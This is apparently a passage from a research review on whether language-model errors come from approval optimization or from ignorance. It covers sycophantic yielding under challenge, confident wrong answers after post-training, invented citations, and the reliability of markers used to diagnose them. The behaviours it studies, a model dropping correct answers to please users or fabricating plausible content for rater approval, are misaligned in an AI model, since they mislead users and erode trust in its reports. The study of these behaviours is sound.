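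Evidence from successive training stages favours yielding as the explanation when a model drops a correct answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on questions they had answered correctly. Base models largely kept their answers after a bare objection. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned them more often than its base model did, even when Yao and colleagues compared answers held with similar certainty. Deference to a claim placed in the question had a different origin, since base models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source before any rater had scored them.

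Other results conflict with this picture. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and co-authors (2026), who found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, and Blank and co-authors (2026), who found that yielding grew mainly during preference training. The studies tested base models in different ways. Base models also have not learned to hold a conversation, so their apparent resistance may partly be a failure to treat the objection as an objection.

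Yao and colleagues also show why a model can seem more resistant without giving the user's claim any less weight. They define the gap as the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this gap. The model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If the model's answer has a probability of 0.60 and the suggested answer 0.30, the gap is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a push of 1.5 overturns the model's answer. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the gap is log 18 ≈ 2.89, and the same push is too small.

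Post-training tends to widen these gaps, just as it made the factual errors in Huang, Li and colleagues' experiments more confident. Some resistance therefore reflects the same confidence, so an investigator who finds an error both confident and resistant should not treat the two as independent evidence. In conversation, however, most of the post-trained models gave up answers with large gaps about as often as those with small gaps once the user named an alternative.

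Like the earlier checkpoint comparisons, none of this isolates the effect of approval. Sharma and colleagues came closer by examining raters' choices directly. In data that Anthropic used for preference training, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though people also tended to prefer truthful replies. Some forms of sycophancy also increased as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. But the researchers tracked biased feedback and agreement with users' stated mistakes, not the "Are you sure?" test, and sycophancy was already present when this training began.

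Resistance in recent commercial models could come from efforts to make them less eager to please. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that post-training raised agreement with a user's stated view in all four open training pipelines it examined, while recent frontier models resisted leading questions such as the one in its title. The paper suggests that those models had a training step the open pipelines lack, but can't identify it. In Huang and Zhang's moral scenarios, Claude Opus 5's verdicts didn't shift under either main kind of objection, even where they were least settled. If developers trained such models to resist objections, an error that persists when challenged would point to a correction for approval-seeking, nearly the reverse of what the marker assumes.

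### Stubborn errors without a rater

Pretraining can also produce stubbornness. If a misconception recurs in the corpus, the model may favor it over the truth too strongly for a mild objection to change its answer. The challenge experiments give this idea little direct support. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, the models Laban and colleagues tested changed 57.7% of their wrong answers, the second-highest rate among seven tasks. The figure doesn't show how many of those changes led to the truth.

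A clearer case involves real evidence of failure. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) showed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model a record of a game move that had just failed. This made the model more likely to choose that move again, by a factor of about 1.7 per token of the move. The effect appeared before any post-training, which suggests that the model was copying text from its prompt. In this model family, preference training, the stage closest to rater approval, removed most of the effect. The result comes from one small family and 60 game positions.

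No published study appears to compare how much models resist challenges to errors whose causes researchers have established independently. Wen and colleagues' reading models would have suited such a comparison because they made the same errors before and after training on a known reward, but the evaluators never replied to the models.

The closest evidence comes from planted errors. In a side experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. Neither ignorance nor approval caused the planted errors, so the experiment can't separate the two. But it shows that a model can reject a false answer placed in its own turn when it has the knowledge to check it, which suggests that ignorance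 errors might be harder to dislodge than approval-optimized ones.

Huang and Zhang planted worked derivations in arithmetic conversations and found that a derivation could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one when the model was challenged. If an approval-trained model writes more convincing justifications, that alone may help it defend its errors better. But the planted derivations gave the same protection with no reward involved.

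## Tests of what the model knows and whether it repeats the error

The experiment with planted numbers suggested that a model drops a false answer more readily when it can check that answer itself. To find out whether this holds for a model's own mistakes, researchers need a knowledge test, which checks whether the model can produce or recognise the right answer under other conditions. They use four main kinds of test, and each can wrongly indicate that a model has or lacks knowledge.

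### Four ways to look for the right answer

The simplest test is to ask the same question several times. In their 2024 study of errors like the one about Greenland, Simhi and colleagues collected six answers to each question. The model produced one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and the other five by drawing tokens at random at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the probable ones. The researchers counted a question as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. They left out the rest, about 5% of the questions in a trial run.

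Sampling can miss knowledge that a model holds weakly. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 0.2 and a single wrong answer 0.8. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 0.06 and 0.94. Five answers sampled at this temperature will all be wrong about 74% of the time, and the most probable answer is also wrong, so the test will usually classify the error as ignorance.

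Strict grading also counts some known answers as ignorance. Simhi and colleagues accepted a response only if its first five tokens contained the stored answer exactly. For a question about which insect Isle of Wight disease affects, the stored answer was "BEE". The researchers added lower-case versions only of answers longer than three letters, so they would have counted a model that answered "bee" as ignorant.

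A model's default guess can look like knowledge when it happens to be right. For example, a model that names the Indian Ocean whenever a question mentions Java will place the Java Trench correctly every time, even if it has learned nothing about the trench.

Simhi and colleagues checked their labels by varying the temperature, the number and length of answers, and the solved examples in the prompt. On 1,000 questions, the labels from different versions of the test agreed 92–94% of the time on average, but only about 80% when one version had no solved examples. All the versions used the same strict matching and the same wording of each question, so they could share a fault despite the high agreement.

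Rephrasing the question helps show whether a model's answer depends on the wording. A model that completes one familiar sentence correctly but fails on every other version may have memorised the sentence without being able to use the fact. But a new wording can also give away the answer or change the question. For example, "Who played the mom on Lost in Space?" could refer to the 1960s television series (June Lockhart) or the 2018 remake (Molly Parker), so a model that switched between the two answers would look ignorant even though both were correct.

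Recognition tests show the model the right answer, among several options or as a claim to verify. They can reveal knowledge the model can't recall unaided, but they also make guessing much easier. If correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always picks "B" will be right on a quarter of four-option questions, and repeating the questions unchanged won't expose it. Shuffling the options will, because the right answer has only about one chance in 4,000 of being "B" in all six of six random orders. Shuffling doesn't expose a model that picks whichever option sounds most familiar. When the test uses claims to verify, a model that calls nearly everything true will seem to know the true ones. Recognition tests can also miss knowledge, for instance when a small model can name a capital city but can't handle lettered options.

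Researchers use probes to look for knowledge in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to sort answers into three groups: correct, wrong despite knowledge, and wrong for lack of knowledge. The groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The probe was right 60–70% of the time under the prompt that caused the most errors, and about 50% of the time under three milder prompts.

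A probe inherits any mistakes in its training labels, which here came from the six-answer test. It may also detect something that correlates with knowledge, such as how common the question's subject is, rather than knowledge itself. When a probe fails, the model may lack the knowledge or the probe may be unable to detect it. Either could explain the failed probe in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

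### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues first identified questions that a model could answer, then changed the prompt to see whether the model would get them wrong. They tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They started with 30,000 questions from TriviaQA and 30,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Prompt | Known TriviaQA questions answered wrongly | Known Natural Questions answered wrongly |
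|---|---|---|
| Asks for accurate, factual answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Asks for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Describes a weak student who needs only half marks, with spelling mistakes | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Gives three solved examples with false answers, such as helium for the symbol H | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The false examples had the largest effect, but that result is hard to interpret. A model trained to continue text may treat three wrong answers as a pattern and reasonably continue it with a fourth. The request for accuracy is more informative because nothing in it encourages a mistake. However, that prompt had only one solved example and the knowledge test had three, so some of the errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the request.

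When the researchers added an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text", the models corrected 9–51% of their errors on known questions but only about 1–3% on unknown ones. Asking for accuracy therefore seems to have both caused and corrected errors in this experiment. The models had already answered the known questions correctly six times, so almost any new prompt had a good chance of bringing back the right answer, which explains part of the difference in correction rates.

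Missing knowledge still caused most of the errors. Under the character prompts, Llama got 7,356 TriviaQA questions wrong because it didn't know the answer and 767 wrong even though it did, so only about 9% of its errors occurred despite knowledge. Of the questions that two models both knew and at least one missed, both missed only 10–36%, so these errors seem to depend more on the model than on the question.

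No rater had scored these base models, so a change of prompt alone can produce such errors, as in the Greenland case. A knowledge test can rule out simple ignorance, but it can't show that approval was the cause.

### Certain and wrong despite knowledge

When a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty, optimization for approval might still seem the most likely cause. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in the same three base models and their post-trained versions. They repeated the six-answer test, then used the prompt about the weak student and another in which a child asks for help with a school project.

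The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model and measure, 10–40% of the wrong answers were classed as certain.

Those percentages apply to a small group of errors. With the child's prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B missed about 3.5% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer, and roughly 20% of those errors had a token probability above the cutoff. The model was therefore certain and wrong on about 7 of every 1,000 questions it could answer.

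Post-trained models made their errors with more certainty. About 20% of base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9. With the child's prompt, the post-trained models also got a larger percentage of the questions whose answers they knew wrong, as calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Errors on known TriviaQA questions, base to post-trained | Errors on known Natural Questions, base to post-trained |
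|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% to 6.7% | 9.6% to 14.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% to 7.5% | 10.7% to 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.1% to 5.3% | 5.8% to 9.5% |

The weak-student prompt also produced an increase in all six comparisons. But the post-trained models received their questions as a chat, and each version of a model had its own list of known questions. Strict matching also counted more right answers as errors for the post-trained models, which more often worded them differently, so the researchers removed 10–45% of the apparent errors.

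Two of the paper's six examples of certain errors are arguably correct. One is Gemma's answer of "Molly Parker" to the Lost in Space question. The other is "species richness" as the measure of how many different species an area has. The stored answer was "biodiversity", but ecologists use "species richness" for that count.

Post-training could have made errors more frequent and more certain by rewarding approval, but imitation of example answers or the chat format could have had the same effect. The base models also made errors with high certainty on questions they knew, so such errors can occur without training that rewards approval.

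Simhi and colleagues argue that high-certainty errors are systematic because they affect many of the same questions under both prompts. For base Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions with a high-certainty error under either prompt had one under both, compared with 5% for equally large random sets of errors. However, the figure for its least certain errors was 23%, so most of the overlap isn't specific to certainty. The post-trained version showed a clearer difference, with 36% for its most certain errors and 14% for its least certain. The comparison only matches questions, so the model may have given a different wrong answer under each prompt.

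### Questions with no available answer

Researchers don't need to test what a model knows if they ask questions it has no means of answering. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) took this approach in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* In August 2026, they put 3,000 questions to a panel of commercial and open models and analysed the answers from 14 of them. A quarter of the questions concerned invented people, places, ideas and works, and another quarter concerned events after the models' training data ended. Another group covered obscure but true facts. For the rest, the model received a document with one value blacked out and had to supply it.

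The obscure facts show why rarity is a poor guide to ignorance. The models answered 23.6% of those questions correctly and without a hedge.

Şenol and colleagues could test directly whether the missing value mattered by putting it back into the documents. The models declined or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing, and gave it correctly in 99.2% of cases when it was present. This is a much cleaner test than asking about facts in a model's memory, because the experimenters control what information the model has. But models that were cautious about documents were not reliably cautious when answering from memory. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked first of the 14 models on the documents and tenth on the invented subjects.

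The benchmark also tests the claim that ignorance leads to hedged mistakes. Three quarters of the questions had answers that no model could have learned, yet Claude 4.5 Haiku gave an unhedged false answer to 11% of all questions and GPT-4o mini to 65%. Those figures come from automatic labels. In a sample that people also labelled, the automatic labels overstated the share of such answers by about 15 percentage points on average. The automatic labels also exaggerated the differences between models, but the models' order on the benchmark's overall score was broadly similar with human labels.

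Missing knowledge alone can't explain such a wide range. Some models may have learned to answer in order to please raters, and others may be better at detecting that a subject is unfamiliar. Şenol and colleagues didn't vary the models' training, so their results can't separate these explanations.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

The proposed diagnosis also says that errors from ignorance look random. One way to measure randomness is to ask a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

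error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average.

For a multiple-choice question, each answer can be written as a list with one number per option. If A is the right answer out of four, the target y is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a choice of B is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let f be the model's answer on one attempt and f̄ its average over all attempts. Then

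E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f̄ − f‖²,

where E is the average over attempts and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences across the options.

Suppose a model picks the correct answer, A, in 25% of attempts and B in 75%. Each choice of B has a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The average answer is (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. The remaining 0.375, or 25% of the error, is variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls this share "error-incoherence". It varies widely between patterns of answers.

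| Model's choices when A is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 25%, B 75% | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 25% |
| Each option 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Pure guessing has an error-incoherence of only 50%, while the model in the last row has 90%, even though it makes the same mistake every time it is wrong. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A high score can therefore come from a model that is usually right, and it doesn't show that the model's wrong answers differ from one another.

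### How error-incoherence changes

Hägele and colleagues asked whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, MMLU, fixing real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question, and for the exam questions they also varied the solved examples in the prompt. Their main measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared differences, but both gave similar trends.

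Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this trend. To test this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. In an example chosen for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

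On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Better accuracy could account for some of that rise. In the worked example, a model that always chooses B has an error-incoherence of 0%, which rises to 25% when the model chooses the correct answer, A, a quarter of the time.

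Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers made errors more consistent. They took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected mathematically, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. Averaging can therefore remove occasional slips but not a mistake the model makes every time.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, but their results give little evidence about how common approval-optimized errors are. They divide bias into a part caused by failing to meet the training objective and a part caused by an objective that differs from what developers intended. An error that training favours because raters wrongly approve of it would add to the second part. The researchers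 believe their tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind, but they worry that such bias would dominate the errors of capable models wherever the objective is poor.

### Repeated and variable errors

If raters prefer a particular wrong answer, training for their approval will increase the model's bias toward that answer, but a repeated error can have other causes. In the 2024 experiment by Simhi and colleagues, Gemma named Roy Keane as Manchester United's longest-serving captain both with and without false examples in the prompt. The right answer was Bryan Robson, and the six-answer test had classed the question as one Gemma didn't know. Misconceptions that recur in the training text can also cause repeated errors.

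Sampling settings can also make an error repeat. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt each time, so its variance is zero and every error counts as bias. Post-training that concentrates probability on one answer has a similar effect at higher temperatures. When Huang, Li and colleagues resampled post-trained Mistral's confident errors on factual questions, the model gave the same wrong answer 68.4% of the time. That rate could reflect such concentration, whether or not raters had favoured those answers.

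A variable error doesn't have to come from ignorance. Gemma normally named Bathsheba as Solomon's mother but answered "Mary" after the false examples, so its answer varied even though it had the knowledge. A model can also make a mistake in a long calculation that it usually gets right.

Optimizing for approval can also produce errors that vary between responses, as the reweighting formula predicts when raters like several wrong answers equally. For example, if any well-formed citation satisfies raters, a model can invent a different reference each time.

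A stronger test would use questions that the model reliably answers correctly but about which raters hold a known false belief. Researchers could train one copy of the model on those raters' judgements and another on the judgements of people who know the facts. If only the first copy made the raters' specific mistakes more often after training, and did so under several different prompts, the errors would be unlikely to come from missing knowledge or a misconception in the training text.

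## How reliable the measurements are

If researchers trained one copy of a model on ratings from misinformed people and another on ratings from informed people, they would still have to measure how the two copies' errors differ. Any such measurement must be reliable, valid and diagnostic. It is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures the marker it is supposed to measure. It is diagnostic if the marker is more common in errors with one cause than in errors with another.

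A measurement can meet one of these standards and fail the others. A program that counts every "I think" as a hedge is reliable because it gives the same result each time, but it would misclassify the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Even a program that recognised tone perfectly would have no diagnostic value if approval-optimized errors and ignorance errors were equally likely to sound confident.

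| Marker | Reliability | Validity | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Token probability changes greatly with the prompt; a stated percentage is steadier | Neither of these measures wording, and scales for wording rest on short lists of phrases | High token probability separates training stages, but nobody has shown that it separates causes |
| Persuasive justification | An automated judge of citations changed about one verdict in six on a second pass | Checks can find false citations, but persuasiveness depends on readers, who may misreport their reasons | Unknown for causes |
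| Plausibility to non-experts | Two people's verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 | One person's approval may be an individual slip | Weak: approval was about 1.5 times as common for wrong answers after RLHF as before it |
| Resistance to correction | Results change with the format of the conversation and between closely related models | Some tests treat abstaining and changing an answer alike | Unknown for causes |

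### Three quantities called confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warned that an answer's wording, a stated percentage and token probability are not interchangeable measures of confidence. The last two are easier to collect, so researchers often use them in place of wording.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated percentages with token probabilities for the same answers. They asked five open models questions from four datasets, requesting a best guess and the probability that it was right. They then kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different prompts. The average token probability was 0.149 after a prompt containing only the question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

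The average calibration error was nearly identical under the two prompts (0.309 and 0.308), but the errors were mostly in opposite directions. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

The prompt also changed which answers looked most certain. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. The stated percentages, which stayed fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702. The better measure therefore depended on the prompt, and it clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

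Most of this shift came from the instruction in the prompt, even when it asked only for a short guess and didn't mention confidence. The shift was weaker in base models. A change of prompt could therefore widen or narrow the measured gap between a base model and its post-trained version even if neither model changed. The shift also makes a fixed threshold, such as the 0.95 that Huang and colleagues used, hard to apply across prompts.

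Stated percentages are steadier. When Kim and Kang showed models their own answers and asked for the probability again, the average probability changed by at most 0.022 in any combination. But the percentages barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong answer from another model. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of the quality of their explanations. A score that stayed near 94% for every answer would be very reliable, but it couldn't separate approval-optimized errors from ignorance errors.

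To measure directly how much confidence wording expresses, researchers need a scale that turns phrases into numbers. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), earlier studies had a language model rate how decisive each sentence was and validated the ratings against a survey of how people interpret 18 phrases, such as "highly likely" and "about even". People express doubt in many other ways in ordinary conversation, so the paper instead introduces a small model trained to score whole sentences.

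*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its scale from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. Language models split each response into separate claims, rate how decisively it makes each one, and compare the claims with further responses to the same question. The agreement between responses is used to estimate the model's confidence, and is a fourth quantity after the three above. The same scale determines which hedges the model learns to use and guides the judge that scores them. A good score therefore shows that the model's hedges match the scale, but readers might still interpret them differently in a real conversation.

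### Agreement between judges

How plausible or persuasive an answer is depends on the reader, so researchers have to ask people, and people disagree. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between different people's verdicts was only 0.63.

Some of this disagreement comes from individual slips, which would cancel out if enough people judged each program. A standard formula from test theory estimates how much that would help. A single person's verdicts correlated with correctness at 0.49. If people's slips are independent, the average verdict of a very large group would correlate with correctness at

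0.49 / √0.63 ≈ 0.62.

Three judges would already agree well with another three, with a correlation of about 0.84, but their average would correlate with correctness at only about 0.56. Adding judges therefore improves reliability much faster than it improves accuracy. The judges share the remaining error, perhaps because they all rely on a few simple tests.

Mistakes that raters share matter most to the explanation that a model's errors come from optimizing for approval. A reward model learns from many raters, so their individual mistakes tend to cancel out while their shared ones remain. One evaluator's approval of a wrong program is therefore weak evidence that the program would fool raters in general.

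Payment can affect verdicts too. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict given with complete confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2. Answering "unsure" also earned $2. An evaluator with an even chance of being right would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming complete confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. Since any rating above 50% counted as approval, the payments may have led some undecided evaluators to approve. The payments were the same before and after RLHF, so they are more likely to have affected the level of false approval than how much it changed.

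Persuasive devices are harder still to label consistently, as the near-chance agreement on Liang and colleagues' style labels showed.

People agree far more readily on whether a short factual answer is wrong. The two annotators who checked 500 of Huang and colleagues' confident errors reached a Cohen's κ of 0.942, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because nearly all the answers fell into one category, a κ this high implies that the annotators disagreed about roughly one answer in the whole sample. But they were judging whether each answer was wrong, so their agreement is no evidence about why the model gave it.

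### An automated judge that drifted

Naboulsi's study of invented citations shows how a measuring method can give wrong results that look precise. A program first looked up each citation in several databases. A language model with web search then judged any the program had not confirmed as real.

Naboulsi tested this system against hand-checked labels. On 50 citations, it was right 96% of the time, but 88% of those citations were real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%. Naboulsi then checked 150 citations from the main study, deliberately including more fabricated ones. On that sample, the system's weighted accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for always answering "real". The two checks used different material and procedures, so the lower score doesn't mean the system got worse.

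Naboulsi was the only annotator in both checks, so nobody knows how often a second person would have given the same labels. Some of the system's apparent mistakes could be Naboulsi's.

The judge also changed during the study. It assessed 31,980 citations in sequence, and called 36.9% of the first 16,500 fabricated, 49.1% of the next 7,500 and 49.8% of the rest. The mix of models, subjects and prompts stayed almost the same, which points to a change in the judge. Among the middle 7,500, the share of verdicts with no recorded checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%. It then fell to 1.1%, but the verdicts didn't return to their earlier pattern, and the data don't explain why.

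Drift like this could easily create a false result. If a researcher submitted all the base model's citations before the post-trained model's, fabrication would seem to rise by about 13 percentage points even if the two models were identical. Naboulsi largely avoided this problem because each stretch of submissions contained a similar mix of citations from the different training stages. A statistical test also found no sign that the drift affected some stages more than others (p = 0.83), although it could have missed a small difference.

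Naboulsi later had the judge reassess 500 of the citations with identical prompts. About one verdict in six changed, mostly to or from "unverifiable". Only nine citations switched between "real" and "fabricated". The judge was therefore fairly consistent once it had reached a firm verdict, but when Naboulsi checked 60 "fabricated" verdicts by hand, 12 were false alarms.

The database program made mistakes in the other direction. In a sample of 20 citations that it had confirmed as real, only 12 were. Naboulsi therefore had the judge review 6,852 citations that the program had accepted. This correction raised the study's main effect by about 14 points. The direction of that effect is fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on which tool checks the citations.

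### Unstable preferences

Developers also use raters' preferences as a measurement, to estimate which answers are better. Wu tested whether raters recognize their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and explained each choice on a separate page. In four of each person's trials, that page showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

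One participant had chosen a reply that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu made the swap after people had chosen, so the experiment casts more doubt on the reasons people give afterwards than on the choices themselves. Wen and colleagues relied on such reasons to explain why their evaluators found wrong answers convincing, so those explanations are weaker evidence than the approval rates.

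Wu also found that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with its raters about 63% of the time.

Unreliable labels can also distort what a reward model learns. Wu trained reward models after randomly flipping different shares of the labels. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. The reward models relied more on length as more labels were flipped. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, which left no information about quality in the labels. A language model trained on such a reward could learn to write long justifications even if no rater had found them persuasive.

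Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't reflect a settled preference. Raters may answer because the task requires it, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever they notice. In their analysis of two datasets of human ratings, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would reverse some close votes, so the natural comparison is with removing the same number of raters at random.

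Consistent raters can still provide invalid measurements. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Even if each gave the same ratings a month later, a developer who averaged their ratings would be mixing two different qualities. When rating the markers, someone who consistently rewards reassurance could easily be mistaken for a reliable judge of accuracy.

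These findings apply less directly to factual questions than to judgements about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. But a rater who can't check two factual answers may see no clear difference between them and so have to choose on some other basis.

### Tests of resistance

Both the correction rate and the abandonment rate can change with small details of a test. Huang and colleagues had models review their previous answers and either confirm them, correct them or reply "I do not know". Llama 3 8B kept 81.4% of its confident right answers, while the closely related Llama 3.1 8B kept 1.9%.

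The scoring makes this difference hard to interpret. A right answer counted as lost if the model replaced it with "I do not know", so the low figure may reflect caution as much as persuasion. The review also removed only 4.9% of Llama 3 8B's confident errors, but this may overstate how often the model kept its answers, because an error counted as removed only if the model expressed doubt or found the right answer. Switching to a different wrong answer was scored the same as keeping the original one.

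The format of the first answer also affects the results. In Wu's test of whether models accept a false account of their own choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 1.5% of cases when its first answer had included reasons, but in 51.7% when it had given only its choice. Leaving out the reasons made four models significantly more likely to accept the false account and one less likely.

### How much high confidence reveals

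Using a confidence threshold of 0.95, Huang and colleagues marked 97 of the Mistral 7B base model's 10,622 errors (0.9%) and 1,366 of the post-trained model's 12,971 errors (10.5%). Errors from the post-trained model were therefore marked about 11.5 times as often as errors from the base model. This likelihood ratio measures the mark's diagnostic value.

If half the errors in a pool come from each model, finding the mark in an error raises the odds that it came from the post-trained model from 1:1 to 11.5:1, a probability of about 92%. If only 5% of the errors come from the post-trained model, the mark raises the odds from 1:19 to about 0.61:1, a probability of 38%. Most marked errors in that second pool would come from the base model, even though the mark is 11.5 times as common in the post-trained model's errors.

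High confidence is also absent from about 90% of the post-trained errors. An error without it, drawn from the evenly divided pool, still has about a 47% probability of being post-trained, down from 50%.

The ratio is uncertain. The conflicting counts in the paper's appendix (63 of 14,305 base-model errors and 1,630 of 11,662 post-trained ones) give a ratio of about 31.7, which would raise the 38% to 63%. The ratio also varies across the five pairs of models in the main results, from about 8 for Mistral Nemo to 31 for Qwen3 8B, so a ratio calculated for one model may not hold for another.

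The measured error rate also depends on the choice of questions. One model gave confident wrong answers 13.2% of the time in a pilot with 2,000 questions, mostly about better-known subjects, and 7.25% of the time on the full set of 22,267 questions.

The larger problem is that the calculation separates errors by training stage rather than by cause. Post-trained errors are a mixture, and many would have occurred whatever raters had approved. Huang and colleagues' counts are therefore consistent with very different likelihood ratios for cause. Suppose that 20% of the post-trained Mistral errors are approval-optimized, and that the rest have the mark as rarely as base-model errors do. The approval-optimized errors would then need to have the mark 49% of the time to produce the overall rate of 10.5%, and the ratio for cause would be about 54. If post-training instead made every kind of error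 more confident to the same degree, both groups would have the mark 10.5% of the time. The ratio would then be 1, and the mark would not help tell the two kinds of error apart.

The same calculation gives much smaller ratios for plausibility. Wen and colleagues' false approval rates before and after RLHF imply ratios of 1.5 to 1.6, depending on the task and reward. These ratios are better evidence about what caused the errors, because the researchers knew each model's reward. However, a model can still give wrong answers after RLHF that optimizing for approval did not make more likely.

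### The circularity problem

To calculate a likelihood ratio for cause, researchers need errors whose causes they have established without using the markers. If people instead label errors as approval-optimized because the answers sound confident and give persuasive reasons, those markers will seem to work even if they can't distinguish the two kinds of error.

Suppose there are 100 approval-optimized errors and 100 others, and half of each group sound confident. Using confidence to identify approval-optimized errors would catch 50% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leave 50% of the others unmarked (its specificity), which is no better than a coin toss. Suppose an annotator who doesn't know the true causes then labels every confident error as approval-optimized and the rest as ignorance. Confidence would have a sensitivity and specificity of 100% when measured against those labels.

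Circular tests can be hard to notice in practice. A researcher might give a language model a definition of approval-optimized errors that mentions an authoritative tone, then use the model's labels to test whether such errors sound authoritative. Adding annotators wouldn't help, since they might agree almost perfectly only because they were all applying the same definition.

Probes trained on a model's internal activity are also limited by their labels. Naboulsi trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to separate fabricated citations from real ones, and it reached an AUROC of 0.886 on citations from new questions. The labels recorded only whether each citation was fabricated, so the probe can't show whether a reward caused the fabrication. If people labeled outputs by tone, a probe trained on those labels would learn to detect tone.

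Researchers could label errors independently of the markers by comparing each wrong answer's probability in the two copies of a model that the counterfactual definition requires. In the worked example of the reweighting formula, approval accounted for 0.25 of the confident error's 0.31 probability, or about 81%. Annotators who had not seen the probabilities could then score each answer for the markers.

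None of the studies described above reports the sensitivity and specificity of any of the four markers against an independent label of cause. Because one error can have both causes, researchers would need separate labels for approval optimization and ignorance. A knowledge test would supply the label for ignorance.
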